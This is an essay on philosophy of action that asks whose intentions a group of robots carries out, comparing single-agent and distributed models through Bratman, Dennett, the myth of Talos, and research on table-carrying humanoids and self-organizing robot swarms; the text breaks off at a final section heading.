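# Whose intentions does a group of robots carry out? Single-agent and distributed models of machine agency

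## What it means to ask whose intention a group of robots carries out

When several machines act on one plan, people describe them as they would human beings, saying that the robots wanted something or that the swarm decided something. These descriptions don't specify whether the agent is the group, each machine in it, the people who set it to work, or nobody. Philosophers of action came to this problem through human groups and companies. Roboticists face it when they choose where in a team the planning should happen, and courts will face it when such a team hurts somebody.

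Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Heave-Ho*, got four humanoid robots to carry a table, standing in two facing pairs along its long edges. One robot acts as leader. A camera on its head takes a picture, which goes with the task instruction to a vision-language model (a program that takes in images and text and produces text). The model outputs one command from a short list: lift, put down, step in some direction, turn, hold or done. A loudspeaker announces the command, the other robots pick it up by microphone, and all of them start the movement at the next time slot in a shared schedule. The robots exchange no data over a network. On each robot, a separate program runs fifty times a second to keep balance and grip, and its only information about the other robots comes from the forces that reach it through the table. When the movement ends, the leader's camera takes another picture. Teams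 of two used this method to move a load around the corner of an L-shaped corridor, and succeeded in seven out of ten trials.

A bystander would say that the robots intend to move the table. That could mean that a single agent with four bodies intends the move. It could also mean that each robot intends its own part, such as stepping backwards while supporting the table's weight. Or the four may intend the move together, as two friends do when they carry a sofa upstairs. Philosophers call this a shared intention, and they disagree about how much it requires beyond individual intentions that fit together. Another possibility is that only the person who gave the instruction intends anything, and the robots are equipment, like a crane.

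The engineering fits some of these readings better than others. A single program chooses every next step, which favours the reading that there is one agent, though that agent would then most obviously be the leader's planner, with the team merely its body. A follower robot could at most intend the current step, since its input doesn't include where the table should end up. It also has very little that could count as an attitude towards its partners, which makes a shared intention hard to find. The intention can always be attributed to the operator, especially since a person can take over as leader and call out the steps.

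In other robot teams, control is more clearly centralized or distributed. In *Multi-Quadruped Cooperative Object Transport* (2025), a planner outside the robots' own control supplies the points of contact, the start signal and the speed of the load, and the four-legged robots only have to pinch the load, lift it and keep hold. If a person is behind that planner, it is natural to say that the person alone intends the move. *Decentralized Navigation of a Cable-Towed Load using Quadrupedal Robot Team via MARL* (2025) describes nearly the opposite arrangement. Four robots towed a box on one-metre cables through a 90-degree turn, each with a map covering only an area about 3.4 metres square around itself. The inner and outer robots had to move at different speeds, and no leader set those speeds.

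### Agents, intentions and plans

An agent is a system that has goals, represents its surroundings and acts on them to reach those goals. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, sets out a similar definition by the philosopher Christian List, in which some of the agent's states encode how things are, others encode how it would like them to be, and it can act on the basis of both. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat agency as a matter of degree and list seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning, and the autonomy to exercise the others without outside control. They see little reason to deny that a robot vacuum cleaner is an agent, as long as we remember how limited its capacities are. They also observe that people still set most of the goals of AI systems, as when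 a passenger gives a driverless taxi its destination. On their view, the robots with the table could still be agents even though somebody else supplied their goal.

Fourie reports a stricter definition from the enactivists, who base agency on how living things maintain themselves and require an agent's norms to come from its own conditions of existence. A table-carrying team does not meet that requirement, however well it plans.

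A plan is an ordered set of steps towards a goal. It may be stored in one place, split across several machines, or not stored as a whole anywhere. An intention is a commitment to a course of action that guides later planning and conduct. A wish lacks this commitment, so a person can wish to win the lottery but can intend only to buy the ticket.

### Bratman: intention as commitment

In the most influential account of that commitment, the philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) treats intentions as parts of larger, partial plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) quotes his description of them as "conduct-controlling pro-attitudes", which people tend to keep without reconsidering and use as a starting point for working out how to act on them. Even the strongest desire does not yet guide conduct in this way.

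A year later, Bratman and two computer scientists turned the account into a design for a machine in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988). They started from the fact that thinking takes time and that the world changes while an agent thinks. An agent that weighed every option afresh at every moment would never get anything done. Their example is a woman who plans to attend a meeting. Her plan gives her a definite problem to solve (how to get there), lets her ignore whatever would keep her from arriving on time, and lets her base other arrangements on the assumption that she will be at the meeting. In the machine version, a filter removes options that clash with existing plans, and a second mechanism overrides the filter when something important enough turns up. The design also keeps a library of recipes separate from the plans the machine has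 adopted, since an agent can know how to rob a bank without intending to rob one.

The account therefore requires a machine to settle on a course before acting, to keep its plans consistent with one another and with what it believes, and to fill in missing steps in time. The machine must also keep to its plan through small disturbances but be able to give it up after large ones.

It is doubtful that the leader of the table team meets this standard. Its planner receives the current picture and the instruction, outputs one movement, and starts again from the next picture. The unchanging instruction and the visible position of the load keep the movements on course, so the planner doesn't need to store a decision about the route.

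Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, found something similar inside a language model. They drew three tests from Bratman and related work: the goal must be present before the action, allow different means of execution, and last until the action is done. Their model wrote programs from prompts that listed two to four sub-tasks. They found an encoding of the next sub-task in 122 of its attention heads (components that bring information from earlier text to the word being written). They could read this encoding out in plain English several words before the relevant code began. When they transplanted it into a program in another language, the model usually carried out the same operation there.

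The encoding also lasted throughout the execution, although the model cannot carry one state forward for that long. It appears to repeatedly retrieve the goal from the prompt and compare it with the code so far. When the researchers changed what a wider set of 250 heads read from the task description, the model switched to the substitute sub-task in about 94 per cent of trials.

Sen Sharma and colleagues conclude that whether the encoding counts as an intention depends on the theory. It counts if the content only has to be explicitly present whenever it drives behaviour, but not if an intention must be one state that the agent holds throughout. This seems too generous in one respect, because they report in passing that models of this size do not reliably stick to a goal when an obstacle appears, and for Bratman much of the purpose of an intention is to resist disturbance.

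Bratman's account has critics. People do many things intentionally without having planned them, such as waving back at a neighbour, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as an open question why plans should explain those cases. Followers of Elizabeth Anscombe deny that an intention is a mental state. They hold that to intend something is already to be on the way to doing it. If they are right, it is a mistake to look for a machine's intention in a commitment stored inside it.

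### Dennett: the intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, asks for much less. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use its material makeup and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will do what its makers built it to do, as with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world, and predict that it will act accordingly. For example, we can predict that a chess computer won't take a knight by assuming it "knows" that it would lose a rook if it did. If this method reliably predicts much of a system's behaviour, Dennett counts the system as a believer in the fullest sense, and he holds that no discovery about its internal workings could show that it only appeared to have beliefs.

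Chen and colleagues also had robots take a load through a door narrower than the load. A spectator who knows nothing about cameras or schedules can predict that the robots will turn the load, because they want to get it through and it does not fit sideways. This prediction does not depend on the robots storing a commitment, and it works the same way for two robots as for one. It can also be wrong, since the teams with the trained planner got through the door in six trials out of ten.

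The standard objection to the intentional stance is that it applies to too many things. Dennett himself applies it to a thermostat, and even to lightning that "wants" the best way to ground. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes that talk of goals is worthwhile only where it unifies behaviour that no single mechanical explanation covers, as when an animal seeks food in many ways in response to many different cues. A thermostat does poorly on this test because one mechanism explains everything it does.

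Strasser and Wilby, in *The AI-Stance*, argue that the intentional stance works for artificial systems only within the domain their designers had in mind, and that people who adopt it are tempted to treat a predictable machine as a morally responsible one. Dennett does not take that step; he keeps a separate "personal stance" for ethical matters. Other critics want more than predictive success before they speak of agency. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that AI systems genuinely have the forms of agency people ascribe to them. Dennett would reply that "genuinely" adds nothing here, and this is where the two camps disagree.

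### One agent or many parts

In the single-agent model, a machine or group of machines is one agent, with one set of intentions and one target for blame. In the distributed model, the group's plan and conduct arise from many parts, none of which contains the whole plan. Neither model is a theory of what intentions are, so a follower of Bratman or Dennett could accept either one for a given team.

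The best reason for the single-agent model is coherence. A load goes to one place, so somebody or something has to decide where. Chen and colleagues argue that a single decision maker gives the team one coherent plan, which separate planners on each robot cannot guarantee. They also tested a system in which every robot ran its own copy of the decision program. It failed all ten trials on each of four tasks and succeeded in six of ten on a fifth, a handover that required only brief cooperation. Their own planner succeeded in 86 per cent of trials across the five tasks. But the comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because they attribute the failures to the copies starting movements at different moments, and separate planners with a common clock might have done better.

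Scale and causal detail both favor the distributed model. A central program needs every robot's observations, and its task grows with each robot that joins. The balance program on each of Chen's robots needs only local observations, so the researchers could train it on two robots and run it on ten in simulation without retraining. Describing the group in terms of its parts also helps engineers locate faults. If the table tips because one robot stepped late, "the team made a mistake" is true but doesn't help the engineer much in finding the cause.

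The table team fits neither model cleanly. It settles what to do in one place and how to stay upright in four.

### Causing harm, deserving blame, owing damages

Suppose the hall is so noisy that one robot's microphone misses the command. The other three robots step, and the table lands on a worker's foot. (Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a reasonably quiet environment.) The robot that stood still helped cause the injury in the same sense that a loose floorboard might have.

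Moral responsibility requires more than that. The usual conditions are that the agent had control over what happened, knew or should have known the possible consequences, and could recognise and respond to reasons against the act. A supervisor who knew about the noise problem and sent the team in anyway meets all three. The robot at most controlled its legs, and it does not meet the other two conditions. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a machine causes harm and neither the machine nor any person meets the conditions.

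Intention matters to blame, but people can be to blame for harm they did not intend. The Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* gives the example of a drunk driver who is rightly blamed for an injury he never meant to cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example from Anscombe, in which a man is paid to pump water into a house and keeps pumping after he learns that the water is poisoned. He does not intend the resulting deaths, because they are not part of his plan, but he is hardly innocent of them.

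Legal liability is a separate matter. It is a duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty, and it can fall on someone who did nothing blameworthy, as when an employer has to pay for an employee's carelessness. It can also fall on a company, which, as Fourie notes, the law treats as a party in its own right. Where intention matters in law, the standard may be less demanding than Bratman's. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) cites a definition by the legal philosopher Antony Duff that does not require planning: a person intends an outcome if he wants it, believes that his act might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. *Acting with AI* (2026), by contrast, bases its approach to liability for AI agents on Bratman's theory of plans and calls the challenge "a problem of distributed action".

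### Five questions

Applying the two models to actual machines involves five questions. The answers can support different models, as they do for the table team.

1. Who supplied the goal? A person did, in the task instruction, although the planner chose every step towards it.

2. Does any part hold the whole plan? The leader's planner has the instruction and the next movement. When no person leads, the route as a whole need not exist anywhere until the robots have walked it.

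3. Does the collective correct itself as one? Partly. Each new picture lets the planner change the team's course, but commands run only from the leader to the followers, and each robot recovers its own balance alone.

4. Does treating the group as one agent improve prediction? It does for the turn at the door. It is no help in predicting which robot will slip.

5. Who has to answer for the result? Causing the accident does not make the robot answerable, and neither does being the leader. The candidates are the people who built the team and sent it in, and the company they work for.

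## Talos: one artificial agent built like a man

Talos is the bronze giant who guards Crete in Greek myth. He works alone, with one body and one task, so he illustrates the single-agent model better than the robots with the table do. "Talos model" is not an established term in philosophy or robotics. Ancient authors disagree about what he was and who sent him, so whose intention he carries out depends on the version.

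### The giant and the Argonauts

The fullest account comes from the *Argonautica*, an epic that Apollonius of Rhodes wrote in the third century BC. Theoi's *Talos* gives the passage in translation, along with the other ancient sources. When the Argonauts, exhausted and thirsty, try to land on Crete on their way home with the Golden Fleece, Talos breaks rocks off the cliff and throws them at the ship. He descends from an old race of bronze men. Zeus gave him to his lover Europa to guard the island, and he runs around it three times a day. His bronze body is invulnerable except at the ankle, where only a thin skin covers a vein.

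The crew back away and would have left, but Medea, a sorceress travelling with them, offers to deal with "that man, whoever he may be", unless he turns out to be immortal. She has them hold the ship out of range. Then she calls on the spirits of death, fixes her eyes on his and sends him images of death. Talos is lifting more stones to keep the ship from anchoring when he grazes his ankle on a sharp rock. Ichor, the fluid gods have instead of blood, runs out like molten lead, and he falls.

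A later handbook of myths, attributed to Apollodorus, records rival versions. Some said Talos was a man of the bronze generation. Others said the smith god Hephaestus gave him to King Minos, and that he was a bull. In this account the vein runs from his neck to his ankles, and a bronze stud closes the lower end. The handbook gives three versions of his death: Medea drives him mad with drugs, or she promises to make him immortal and then pulls out the stud, or an Argonaut called Poeas shoots him in the ankle.

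The poet Simonides, who lived about two centuries or more before Apollonius, called Talos "the crafted man". In his story, the Sardinians refuse to hand Talos over to Minos, and Talos leaps into a fire, then clasps them to his hot chest until they die.

### A machine or a living creature

Adrienne Mayor, a classicist at Stanford, regards Talos as a robot. In Smithsonian magazine's *Was Talos, the Bronze Automaton Who Guarded the Island of Crete*, she explains that a robot moves on its own, interacts with its environment and has inner workings and a power source, and that Talos fits this description. In the same article, the historian Minsoo Kang disagrees, saying that the Greeks saw Talos as "not a mechanical being but very much a living creature". Mayor responds by asking what living creature has a metal body and a bolt to seal its circulation.

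Mayor's *Talos, Pandora, and the Trojan Horse as Products of Technology* adds evidence from painted vases. On one from the fifth century BC, Jason kneels at the giant's ankle and works at the bolt with a tool. Mayor takes the tool as a sign that the painter thought of Talos as manufactured, though surgeons also use tools on human bodies. She names Hesiod, around 700 BC, as the first to describe Talos, but her article has the placeholder "REF" instead of a line number. The phrase from Simonides is better early evidence that Talos had a maker, even though it survives only in a Byzantine lexicon written about fifteen centuries later.

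Kang's reading fits Apollonius, who mentions neither a maker nor a bolt, while Mayor's fits Simonides and the vases. Apollonius's word *syrinx* is also ambiguous. The Harvard scholar Gregory Nagy told the magazine that Apollonius chose a word for "vein" over the ordinary word for "pipe", but *syrinx* can also mean pan-pipes, and an ancient commentator explained it as the bolt.

Knierim (2026), in *The Bloody Syrinx*, an article for the Classical Association, bases a reading of the whole episode on this double meaning. On this reading, Apollonius is alluding to the poet Theocritus, whose Cyclops plays the pan-pipes and treats his lovesickness with song. Medea rejects that gentle cure when she destroys a giant who resembles the Cyclops. Knierim also argues that Apollonius replaced the bolt in earlier versions with a membrane because the Greek word for it can mean a wedding song. If so, Apollonius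 chose the giant's anatomy to make an allusion, and it is poor evidence of how Greeks pictured a machine.

### Whose intention is behind the throw

When Talos throws a rock, he could be carrying out his maker's intention, his owner's or his own. The case for the maker's intention is the weakest, because Apollodorus reports only that Hephaestus gave Talos to Minos. Brouwers points out in *Talos, the bronze guardian* that this merely suggests Hephaestus also made him. Still, a smith who builds a guard presumably has a purpose for it, and Mayor describes Talos as "programmed" to spot ships and throw boulders at strangers.

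There is more support for the view that Talos carries out the intentions of whoever put him to work. Apollonius says that Zeus gave him to Europa to guard Crete. Europa gives no orders, so Zeus set the task and she benefits from it. The *Minos*, a dialogue attributed to Plato, makes Talos an official who plainly acts for King Minos, taking his laws round the villages three times a year on bronze tablets.

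Zeus can't have mentioned this particular ship in his order, though. Talos has to notice the ship, judge that it is coming in, find a rock and aim. Bratman expects an agent with an intention to fill in missing steps like these.

Medea's methods are the best evidence that Talos has a mind that can do this. Knierim argues that Talos's sight is his weak point, because he can see the phantoms she sends and they frighten him. Knierim also says that the spirits of death devour Talos's soul, but Apollonius calls those spirits "soul-eating" in general, so the word doesn't prove that Talos has a soul. The attack can also be explained with less appeal to a mind. Powers (2002), in *Magic, wonder and Scientific Explanation in Apollonius, Argonautica 4.1638–93*, describes Medea's anger as befuddling the giant so that he loses his balance. A robot can also stumble when a bright light shines into its camera.

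The promise of immortality is harder to explain without giving Talos desires of his own. It works only on a listener who understands it, believes it and wants to go on living, and the order to guard Crete did not include that wish. Mayor told an interviewer that neither the maker nor the owner had expected Talos to develop his own desires. The ancient passages don't record what they expected, and Apollodorus offers the promise as only one of three stories. Another, in which Talos is shot in the ankle with an arrow, doesn't require him to have a mind.

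Talos could throw the rock intentionally and still carry out the intention of his owner, Zeus. A night watchman likewise intends to stop a burglar, and does so because his employer wants the building guarded. The scholars in Knierim's survey tend to stress only one of the two intentions. Mori defends Medea because Talos attacked without provocation, which treats the attack as Talos's own. Rose argues that Talos was doing his duty and that readers would identify with him as a victim.

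### What the single-agent model takes from him

The single-agent model is based on a simplified Talos. He has one body, so it is clear where the action takes place. A single controller both sees the ship and throws the rock. He follows one standing order, to keep strangers off Crete, and has one point of failure, his ankle. If a rock hits a sailor, only one party is to blame.

The myth supports the last two features less well than the others. In Apollonius, the giant's ankle gives way only after Medea attacks his eyes. An injured sailor could also be unsure whether to blame Talos or Zeus. The model ensures only that no second machine shares the blame, so it suits a robot ethics that, as the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh complains, focuses on single machines.

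### Twenty tripods and one household

Hephaestus also built machines in groups. In Book 18 of the *Iliad*, in the translation on Perseus, the goddess Thetis finds him sweating over twenty tripods, three-legged stands for his hall. He has put golden wheels under them so that, "at his wish", they can roll "of themselves" into the gathering of the gods and return home. The tripods move on their own to carry out his purpose.

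Aristotle mentions these tripods in his discussion of the household in *Politics*. He imagines tools that do their own work, "obeying or anticipating the will of others", such as a shuttle that weaves by itself. If such tools existed, he writes, master craftsmen would not need servants and masters would not need slaves. He also holds that every household is under one head, so all its tools, however many, would carry out one person's will.

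*Did the Greeks Believe in Their Robots?* argues that Athenians found self-moving machines plausible because slaves already provided a model for them. The article also reports Sylvia Berryman's objection that such stories contain little that is mechanical and much that suggests divine intervention. The tripods go where Hephaestus wants whether wheels or magic move them, so this objection does not change whose intention they carry out.

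Serving somebody else's purpose doesn't show that something has no intentions of its own. Aristotle calls a ship's lookout a living instrument of the pilot, and a slave a living part of his master. But a lookout who sees a reef and shouts intends to warn the crew, whoever he works for. Aristotle's household is full of people with intentions, though he counts only the master's. Hephaestus's golden handmaids raise the same difficulty, because in *The Iliad* they have sense, reason and speech, and do as he tells them.

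Hephaestus's tripods don't raise the question of whether a machine has intentions of its own, because Homer gives them no sight, speech or choice about where to go. They don't fit the distributed model either, since Hephaestus knows the whole plan. We can therefore infer little about whose intentions are being carried out from the number of bodies. Twenty tripods carry out one wish, much as several modern robots can run under one controller, while Talos alone may act on both Zeus's purpose and a wish of his own.

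### Can Talos be to blame?

Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, argues that a robot can be a moral agent without being a person. He sets three conditions:

1. The robot is significantly autonomous from its programmers and operators.
2. We can explain its behaviour only by ascribing to it some disposition or "intention" to do good or harm.
3. It behaves in a way that shows an understanding of responsibility to some other moral agent.

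A robot that meets all three has moral rights as well as responsibilities.

Talos meets the first condition easily, since nobody steers him on his rounds. The second is harder to meet because it requires behaviour that can be explained only by an intention to do good or harm. A rule such as "throw rocks at approaching ships" explains everything he does to the Argonauts, without any ill will. Explaining his response to the promise of immortality does require beliefs and desires, but a desire to live for ever is not an intention to do good or harm. Whether he meets the condition also seems to depend on who is explaining his behaviour. Hephaestus, if he built the giant, could describe the workings without mentioning intentions, but Medea could not. On the third condition, Apollonius shows Talos guarding Europa's island, much as a guard dog would, but never shows whether he understands this as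 something he owes her.

Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, raise an objection that would apply even if Talos met all three conditions. They use Alfred Mele's account, in which an agent's autonomy depends partly on its history, to argue that a robot could have every capacity that moral agency usually requires and still not be responsible, because it was engineered. On this view, the dispute between Mayor and Kang affects whether Talos can be blamed. He could be responsible for throwing rocks if he was the last of a bronze race, but not if Hephaestus built him, even if he threw the same rocks for the same reasons. This is odd because people don't choose their starting point either, so the argument needs a reason why a designer undermines autonomy when parents and teachers do not.

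*Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* answers Sullins on more practical grounds. Even if a machine had the right kind of control and knowledge, it is hard to understand what holding it responsible would involve. In the myth, Medea stops Talos, but nobody reproaches or punishes him.

Radanliev (2026), in *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence*, treats Talos as a case of delegated agency, which he defines as artificial agency that people authorise and limit for specific purposes. He holds that responsibility belongs to those who delegate and design, not to Talos. Talos's mandate is to repel or destroy, but he cannot tell a pirate from a trader or a refugee, so the moral problem lies in giving such a guard the power to use force. Radanliev sees the same problem in automated border enforcement.

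The case of the Argonauts, who only wanted shelter, supports Radanliev's point about the mandate, but other details fit less well. Radanliev lists explicit override mechanisms and human oversight among the features that his cases share. The golem of Jewish legend has an override, since Rabbi Loew deactivates it before every Sabbath. But in the ancient passages neither Europa nor Minos can call Talos off, and the only person who pulls out the stud is an enemy. Radanliev also writes that Talos "does not deliberate", which is hard to reconcile with Talos accepting an offer of immortality.

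The argument also has a gap. Radanliev defines moral agency as requiring normative understanding and accountability, and he holds that artificial systems lack it. It follows that Talos is not to blame, but this doesn't show that somebody else is, because the people behind a machine are to blame only if they meet the usual conditions of control and foresight.

Suppose Talos sinks a boat full of refugees. Zeus is easy to blame, because he could foresee that harmless strangers would come and made no exception for them. Here Radanliev's account does better than Sullins's, which focuses on Talos's dispositions. If Medea's drugs drive Talos mad and he throws rocks at a Cretan village, she is to blame, and Zeus shares the blame only if he should have guarded against it. Suppose instead, as Mayor suggests, that Talos develops a wish nobody gave him, leaves his post to pursue it and lets pirates land.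 If Zeus could not have foreseen this, and Talos is not a moral agent, there is a responsibility gap. Radanliev would still hold Zeus responsible because he delegated the task, which would make Zeus liable but not to blame.

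## Robots that join under one controller

Hephaestus's tripods have many bodies and serve one purpose, but Homer doesn't explain what connects them. With modern robots, we can trace the connection message by message. In *Mergeable nervous systems for robots* (2017), Mathews, Christensen and colleagues programmed up to ten robots to grip one another, hand control to a single unit and move as one body. The robots could also separate, and replace the controlling unit when it failed.

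### How ten robots become one

Each robot is round and wheeled, 17 centimetres across, with a camera, coloured lights and a three-fingered gripper. To connect, it pushes its fingers into a ring around another robot's body and opens them. Until it connects, it controls itself. Mathews and colleagues call the unit that makes a robot's decisions the "brain unit", so a robot on its own is its own brain unit.

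When one robot grips another, its brain unit cedes authority to the other robot's brain unit. The connected units form a tree with that brain at the root. The handover takes a single message, which describes the hardware of the newly attached units, the angles at which they connect and any broken parts. The message passes from unit to unit up to the brain, and each unit on the way adds details of its own place in the body. Every unit stores a description of itself and the units below it, so only the brain has a description of the whole body.

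Each unit processes its own camera images and sends up a summary, such as the position of an object. A unit that receives several summaries combines them before passing them on. The brain then chooses an action and sends down a general command, such as "retreat", which each unit translates into instructions for its own wheels. The commands don't depend on the body's shape, so the same program works in a large robot and a small one.

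The main test used ten units and a moving green object. A robot had to point at the object by switching on the three green lights nearest to it, and back away if the object came too close. While all ten units were separate, the three robots within range each reacted independently. The ten then merged into two larger robots. Each pointed with only the three lights on its whole body that were nearest to the object, and coordinated all its wheels to back away. The two then merged into one ten-unit robot, which did the same. In another demonstration, the units formed a spiral, split into single robots and then merged into three larger robots of different shapes. Splitting is quick because the top unit of each departing segment already stores a description of everything below it.

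A larger body reacts more slowly because a signal about the object has to reach the brain and the command has to travel back. The longest reaction time is 2 × *L* × *t*, where *L* is the number of units on the longest path from the brain and *t* is the delay between neighbours. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the four-unit robot needed up to 0.4 seconds and the ten-unit robot up to one second, while ten units in a straight line would need up to two seconds.

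Mathews and colleagues show that robots can merge in this way, but not how reliably. Their pictures of the pointing task come from a single run, they wrote the rules for the task by hand, and they give no success rate.

To detect failures, the brain sends out a regular signal, called a heartbeat, which each unit acknowledges and passes on. A unit that stops receiving the heartbeat treats the unit above it as faulty. Mathews and colleagues had eight units form a Y and then injected a fault into the brain. The three units attached to it let go, and each became the brain of a separate robot. These three robots then merged into one, with a shape as close as possible to the original. When the researchers next disabled a unit elsewhere in the body, the robot dropped the part that contained it and recruited two new units to restore the Y.

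### A temporary hierarchy without physical contact

Zhu, Oguz and colleagues (2024), in *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms*, extended the idea to robots that don't touch. They used small wheeled robots, and drones with downward-facing cameras. Two robots may communicate only if one is in the other's view. The wheeled robots use no sensors of their own, so without a drone they can't sense their surroundings.

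Every robot starts with the same software, as the brain of a system that contains only itself. When two robots meet, each tries to recruit the other. They compare their systems' scores, and the robot from the lower-scoring system becomes a subordinate of the other, bringing its own subordinates along. By default the score is random, so chance usually decides which robot leads. The brain has a map of the formation it needs, and gives each direct subordinate the part that concerns the robots below that subordinate. The subordinate fills its part by recruiting other robots and dividing the map again. Robots send sensor information up this hierarchy and movement instructions down it.

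The subordinates keep some control of their own. Each one calculates its velocity as a sum:

velocity = hierarchical + local + global

The hierarchical term comes from the robot directly above and keeps the subordinate in its place in the formation. The local term comes from the subordinate's own goals and information about what is nearby, such as an obstacle. The global term covers whatever requires the whole system to act, including the brain's goals, but any member can initiate it in an emergency.

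Zhu and colleagues tested the design on five missions, with up to 12 real robots and at least five trials per mission. The robots completed every mission. In one, they had to find the larger of two openings in a wall. The robots that detected an opening voted according to its size, and the first robot to propose the winning opening became the new brain. In another, a robot went missing, and the brain split the rest of the group in two. One part waited while the other followed landmarks to the lost robot, brought it back and merged with the first. In simulation, groups of up to 125 robots always assembled in the time allowed, but about a fifth of the trials with 220 to 250 robots ran out of time.

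Zhu and colleagues explain that if the brain fails, the nearest robot automatically takes its place and keeps the same formation and mission goals. In a simulation with 65 robots, each robot, including the brain, had a two-in-three chance of failing. The remaining robots reorganised and continued in all 50 trials. With real robots, a drone's failure sometimes cut off the wheeled robots below it, and the rest continued without them.

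In a later version, the brain can get a plan from outside the group. In *Online automatic code generation for robot swarms*, Zhu, Dorigo and Heinrich (2025) gave the robots no program for avoiding obstacles. When the robots got stuck, the brain sent the language model DeepSeek R1 a description of the mission, the robots and the obstacles, with a request to improve the code. The brain then installed the new program and passed it on to the other robots. A group of 34 simulated robots got past the obstacles in 17 of 20 trials, and six real robots did so in a demonstration. In the three failed trials, the new code had removed the brain's mechanism for detecting that other robots were stuck, so some of them stayed behind.

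### One agent in many places

These systems are good evidence that many bodies can form a single agent. The ten-unit robot is unified because information from every part feeds into one decision, which controls every part. Physical contact contributes little to this unity, since even units that grip one another communicate over Wi-Fi. Zhu's robots have the same two-way communication while separated by open floor. They are closer to a single agent than the table-carrying team, whose followers receive commands but send no reports to the leader.

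Joining can even produce an agent where there was hardly one before. An agent has to represent its surroundings, which a wheeled robot cannot do on its own. The robot can respond to an obstacle only when a drone supplies information about it.

Zhu and colleagues also want users to be able to program the group as if it were a single robot that can change its shape. *Auto-HSI* (2026), a study of people who control a swarm through a language model, suggests combining its system with theirs, so that an operator could address the whole swarm through any robot in view.

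The subordinates' local decisions need not make each of them an agent too. A person's hand pulls back from a hot stove before the person has decided anything, and we don't count the hand as a second agent. The three failures with the language model are a bigger problem for the single-agent reading, because the stranded robots still ran the group's program but their difficulties no longer affected the group's decisions. So the group was less of a single agent in those trials than in the others, even though it nominally had the same members.

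A group of robots with a single controller isn't necessarily an agent with intentions. The ten-unit robot only follows a rule about a green object, so it is in much the same position as Dennett's thermostat. The single-agent model can still apply when a robot's parts are spread out in space, provided that they share a controller, but applying it to a swarm without one requires a different argument.

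### A new controller in the middle of a task

Suppose the robot acting as the brain fails halfway through a mission and another takes over. Whether the same agent is still acting depends on what we identify the agent with.

If the agent is the unit in charge, a new agent takes over whenever another unit becomes the brain. Zhu and colleagues' software fits this reading, since a system's identifier is the identification number of its brain. After a change, the new number spreads by one connection per time step, so members of one system briefly carry different identifiers. But this is weak evidence, because the engineers could have given the system a permanent number without changing its behavior.

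The agent could instead be the organised group, which can outlast its brain, just as a ship's crew can finish a voyage under the first mate after the captain dies. Dennett's method supports this answer. A spectator who predicts that the robots will go through the passage, because they want to reach the far end, predicts equally well before and after the change.

The agent can't be identified with the program and its goals. All the robots start with the same software, so two groups that never met would then count as one agent. For the same reason, many copies of one language model don't become a single agent just by sharing a program.

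For Bratman an intention is a commitment, so it doesn't survive the merger merely because the new brain pursues the same goal. The new brain might pursue that goal only because the researchers installed it in every robot at the start. Similarly, two soldiers with identical orders can each carry them out without either taking over the other's decision.

The failure tests can't show whether a commitment belongs to the group, because the mission was to go straight through a passage and a new brain could work out what to do from the installed goal and the current sensor reports. A better test would have the brain choose between two equally good openings, then disable it on the way to the chosen one. If its replacement kept going to that opening without deciding again, the commitment would belong to the group. The mission with the vote is closer to this test, because the new brain carries out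 a choice that the group made before it took charge. But the new brain was put in charge because it had proposed that choice, so it would probably have chosen the same way on its own.

A robot that loses contact becomes the brain of its own system again and returns to its original settings, so it drops whatever it took on by joining. This supports the view that commitments belong to the group.

The eight-unit robot of Mathews and colleagues is a harder case, because after its brain failed there were three robots with three controllers. If a single agent existed before and after this split, it didn't exist during it. But the heartbeat includes instructions on what the parts should do if they detect a fault, so the old brain's last commands can govern what happens after it fails. I would call the result a successor that carries out its predecessor's plan. Zhu's group is more plausibly the same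 agent throughout, because it replaces its brain without breaking up.

*Facultative Swarming* (2026) considers the opposite change, in which a centrally controlled team falls back on self-organisation when conditions require it. If the central controller loses influence gradually, there may be no exact moment when one agent becomes many.

### Can a robot without a location be responsible?

Gladden (2016), in *The Diffuse Intelligent Other*, considers whether such a machine could be responsible for its own actions. He starts from the view that a robot could be responsible if it had humanlike autonomy and "metavolitionality", roughly the capacity to have wishes about one's own wishes, as when a smoker wants to stop wanting cigarettes. Some who hold this view add that only a robot with one compact body could have these capacities, which would rule out a scattered, decentralised collective such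 as a swarm.

Gladden responds that distributed computing makes possible a robot with a single intelligence but no single, lasting body. He calls such a robot "nonlocalizable". Its components interact at a distance and constantly join and leave. He classifies these robots by their autonomy, volition and localizability, and uses this classification to examine how far they could be moral and legal actors, responsible for what they do.

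The view Gladden opposes conflates being scattered with being decentralised. Zhu's robots are scattered, but they aren't decentralised while they have a brain. If responsibility requires a single point of view from which to weigh reasons, the lack of a central decision-maker could rule it out, but distance between the parts could not. Gladden seems to be right on this point.

His opponents have a better argument, which is that the body doesn't last. We can hold a party responsible only if we can find the same party after the act. Suppose the rescue group in Zhu's mission hits and injures a bystander, then merges with the group that stayed behind. The merged group may have a brain that was not in charge at the time. Each robot stores the identifier of the last system it belonged to, so that its former group can't immediately recruit it back, but after another merger or two this identifier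 would no longer be the rescue group's. Permanent records could solve this practical problem, but they would not show that the merged group is the agent that caused the injury.

Neither Mathews's nor Zhu's robots come close to meeting Gladden's conditions. They can't question the goals that people gave them, let alone wish for different ones, so responsibility for an injury falls on people, as it did with the table team.

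### How many minds people see

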